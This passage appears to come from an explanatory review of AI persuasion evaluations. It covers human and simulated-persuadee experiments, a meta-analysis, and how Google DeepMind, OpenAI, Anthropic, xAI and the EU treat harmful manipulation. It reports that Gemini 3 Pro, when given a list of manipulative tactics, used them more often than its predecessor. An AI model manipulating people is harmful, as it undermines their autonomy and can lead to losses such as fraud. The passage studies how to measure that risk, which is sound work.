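In November, GPT-5 came first with the plain instruction and last with the facts instruction. The November estimates are imprecise, but GPT-4.1 also did much worse with the facts instruction in August, so the drop is probably real. Testing with only one of these instructions would have led to opposite conclusions about OpenAI's models, depending on which one was used. Someone misusing a model could try several prompts and keep the best, so a risk evaluation should do the same and report each model's highest score.

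The side the AI argued mattered more than the model. In the second experiment, where the AI always argued against the participant's first answer, Claude's effect was 26.2 points when it argued for a policy and 11.8 when it argued against one. That 14.4-point difference is about twice the gap between Claude and Grok in the overall ranking. Chen and colleagues point out that the first figure comes from people who initially opposed the policy and the second from people who supported it. The opponents may have had weaker priors, or the arguments for these two policies may have been better, but two issues are too few to tell.

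Chen and colleagues also had a language model rate ten persuasive strategies in 4,790 conversations. Urging people to act, for instance by calling a state representative, had the strongest association with persuasion, while citing sources and numbers had almost none. The ratings measured how prominent the evidence was, not how many claims were made, so the second result may not conflict with the evidence that people are persuaded by the number of claims. Persuasion may also have led to the calls to action rather than the reverse, since an AI is more likely to suggest calling a representative once someone has started to agree.

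The models almost never refused to take part. In the second experiment, the researchers found one conversation in which Claude was supposed to argue for only one side but discussed both.

### Simulated persuadees

Some tests replace the human participant with a second language model. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these substitutes change their beliefs as people do.

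In one study, people rated their agreement before and after a conversation with an AI, and after each of its messages. In most of the 255 conversations, GPT-5 argued against the participant's initial view. In one analysis, 44 people moved an average of about 4 points out of 100 towards the AI's side, and 40 moved about 44. The second group moved mostly at the start and then drifted part of the way back. The combined average of about 23 points would describe hardly anyone in either group.

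This doesn't establish that there are two types of people, because the statistical method divides any sample into as many groups as the researcher requests. Moore and colleagues say their groups mainly reflect how much people's ratings changed in total. Asking the same questions repeatedly may also have affected the answers. Still, repeated ratings show when people's ratings changed, which a single rating at the end can't.

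Moore and colleagues then compared ordinary prompted models with a simulated person built around a Bayesian network, a diagram of beliefs in which a change in one alters the probability of others. For the claim that social media are making people stupid, a related belief might be that short videos reduce attention spans. The simulation works in three steps:

1. A language model splits the persuader's message into separate claims and judges which beliefs each one supports or undermines.
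2. The network raises or lowers the probability of those beliefs, and of the main claim with them.
3. A language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs.

One test used a deliberately bad persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the claim. The ordinary prompted model moved about 8 points more for this persuader than for GPT-5. In one conversation about internet censorship, it moved 89 points after bare repetition, but less than one point when GPT-5 argued the same side. The Bayesian network moved about 7 points less for the bad persuader than for GPT-5. Moore and colleagues didn't test the bad persuader on people in this comparison, but people seem very unlikely to find it more convincing than GPT-5.

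The choice of simulated listener also changed the ranking of persuaders. Moore and colleagues tested five advanced models and the bad persuader. The bad persuader ranked second of the six when the listener was an ordinary prompted model, first when the researchers described the network of beliefs to that model without having it do the calculations, and last when the listener used the full Bayesian network. A developer who used the ordinary simulated listener to train or rank models could end up rewarding messages that wouldn't work on people.

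There is less evidence that the Bayesian network behaves like a person. GPT-5.4 read the conversations and scored how human the listener seemed, giving the network 81.3 out of 100, real people 80.0 and the ordinary prompted model 64.7. These scores are a language model's judgement, but Moore and colleagues also compared the simulations with the beliefs of people who had started from similar positions. The average error was 0.143 for the network and 0.145 for the prompted model, a difference they describe as a pilot result. There is good reason to distrust prompted models as stand-ins for people, but not yet enough evidence that the network is a reliable replacement.

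The network does represent a prior as a set of connected beliefs, which evaluators need. Two simulated people can therefore both start at 50 and respond differently to the same message. To make the network realistic, researchers would need to ask people about many more related beliefs than a typical survey does.

### Pooling the studies

A meta-analysis combines the results of several studies to get a more precise estimate. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* pooled 12 comparisons of AI and human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is roughly:

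g = (average for AI − average for humans) / standard deviation of the answers

The pooled g was 0.02 (interval −0.05 to 0.09), so AI and humans looked equally persuasive on average. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, that is an AI advantage of half a point (interval about −1 to 2).

But this average combines different kinds of outcome, and only one of the 12 comparisons measured behaviour, by counting how often people followed advice in a quiz. Dividing by the standard deviation puts the outcomes in the same unit, but it also makes the result depend on how varied the audience's priors are. A 2-point advantage gives a g of 0.08 if the standard deviation is 25, but 0.2 if participants have similar views and the standard deviation is 10.

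About 76% of the variation between the results came from something other than sampling error, so AI probably did better than humans in some settings and worse in others. Differences in the model, the subject and whether people could reply to the AI together seemed to account for 82% of that variation. However, this analysis estimated six numbers from 12 results, and it implied that the older GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 when the other factors were held constant. The researchers warn that the analysis may have fitted noise.

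The average is also based on older technology. The search for studies ended in May 2025, the newest model included was Claude 3.7, and seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message rather than a conversation. The result therefore doesn't contradict the trials against expert humans, in which newer AI systems were clearly more persuasive.

### Google's threshold for harmful manipulation

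Companies that develop advanced AI publish safety frameworks that describe the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to release without extra protection. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. Under version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), published in April, a model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" while people interact with it. The model must also be likely to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI.

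The definition doesn't specify an effect size or an audience. It sets no threshold for how many people a model would have to persuade, how firmly they would have to hold their original views, or how long the change would have to last. Google DeepMind calls the level exploratory and says it may change substantially as research develops.

Below this level, the company sets "alert thresholds" to give warning that a model might reach the level before its next full assessment. These can be based on both test results and expert judgement. If a model crosses one, the company examines it more closely and may then add protections, or raise the threshold if it decides that the model is still far from the dangerous level. A model that reaches the level itself needs a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before the public can use it.

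Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company applied the level to one model. In a study of 610 people in the United Kingdom, 421 talked to an AI with instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative tactics it could use, and 189 read cards. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards on most measures. It did not change them significantly more than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it used manipulative tactics more often. The company concluded that the results did not come near the alert thresholds, but its account of the test gives no figure for them, so outsiders can't check this.

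The sample was too small to rule out a sizeable difference between the two models. Even if 421 people had talked to each model, only about half would have started on the opposing side and so could have flipped. If about 30% of those people flipped, the margin of error on the difference between the models would be roughly 9 percentage points.

The comparison with cards also doesn't match the wording of the level. A swindler without AI would talk to people or hire someone to do it, not hand out cards with arguments on them. To find out how much harm AI adds, an evaluator should compare it with a human manipulator who has the same goal and budget.

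Even if a threshold stated an effect size, it would also need an estimate of reach to define severe harm. Suppose an AI persuades one person in a hundred to send $5,000 to a fraudster. Victims would lose $50,000 over 1,000 conversations and $500 million over 10 million. The field experiment by Velez and colleagues is one of the few sources for an estimate of reach.

Google DeepMind still tests its newer models for manipulation. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has 15 pages on manipulation, including sections on threat models, the capability assessment and testing by outside groups. The chapter on safeguards against misuse has separate sections on cybersecurity and on chemical and biological threats, but none on manipulation.

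### Other companies and the European Union

In 2024, OpenAI scored persuasion as a separate risk and rated GPT-4o medium. *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* criticises OpenAI for giving a single rating to mixed results from different forms of communication. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories its Preparedness Framework tracks and said it would address the risk by other means, such as usage rules for its products. Since then, no persuasion score under that framework has been able to delay a release.

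Anthropic took a similar position in the October 2024 version of its safety policy. It acknowledged the risk of highly persuasive models but said that researchers didn't yet understand the risk well enough for the company to make commitments. By contrast, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation as one of three dangerous capabilities, alongside cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction.

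The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative practices, but, as Akbulut and colleagues note, only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, which lists harmful manipulation as one of four major risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. The code comes closer than Google's framework to naming an audience, since it refers to large populations and to people who make high-stakes decisions. It sets no effect size and lets each company define its own risk levels.

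Experiments can't directly test whether an AI meets the legal standard of significant harm, because no ethics committee would let researchers seriously harm participants. Akbulut and colleagues therefore used small sums of money and invented products instead. Neither the study nor the law provides a way to infer significant harm from those results.

### What each evaluation covers

The table rates the evaluations in this section, with the field experiment for comparison, on six factors that affect how to interpret a persuasion score. "Partly" means that researchers recorded only one aspect of the factor or controlled it through the design. None gets a "yes" for prior agreement, because none measured how much evidence it would take to change a participant's mind. The table leaves out DeliberationBench, which doesn't test a model that is trying to persuade.

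| Evaluation | Prior agreement | Party identity | Attention | Durability | Behaviour | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Partly: starting side | No | Partly: at least five exchanges | No | Yes: petitions and small sums | No |
| Chen and colleagues | Partly: starting side | No | No | No | No | No |
| Moore and colleagues, simulated people | Partly: starting belief and related beliefs | No | No | No | No | No |
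| *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* | No | No | No | No | Partly: one result in 12 | No |
| Velez and colleagues, field experiment | Partly: starting side and extremity | No | Partly: everyday use | No: follow-up cancelled | No | Yes |
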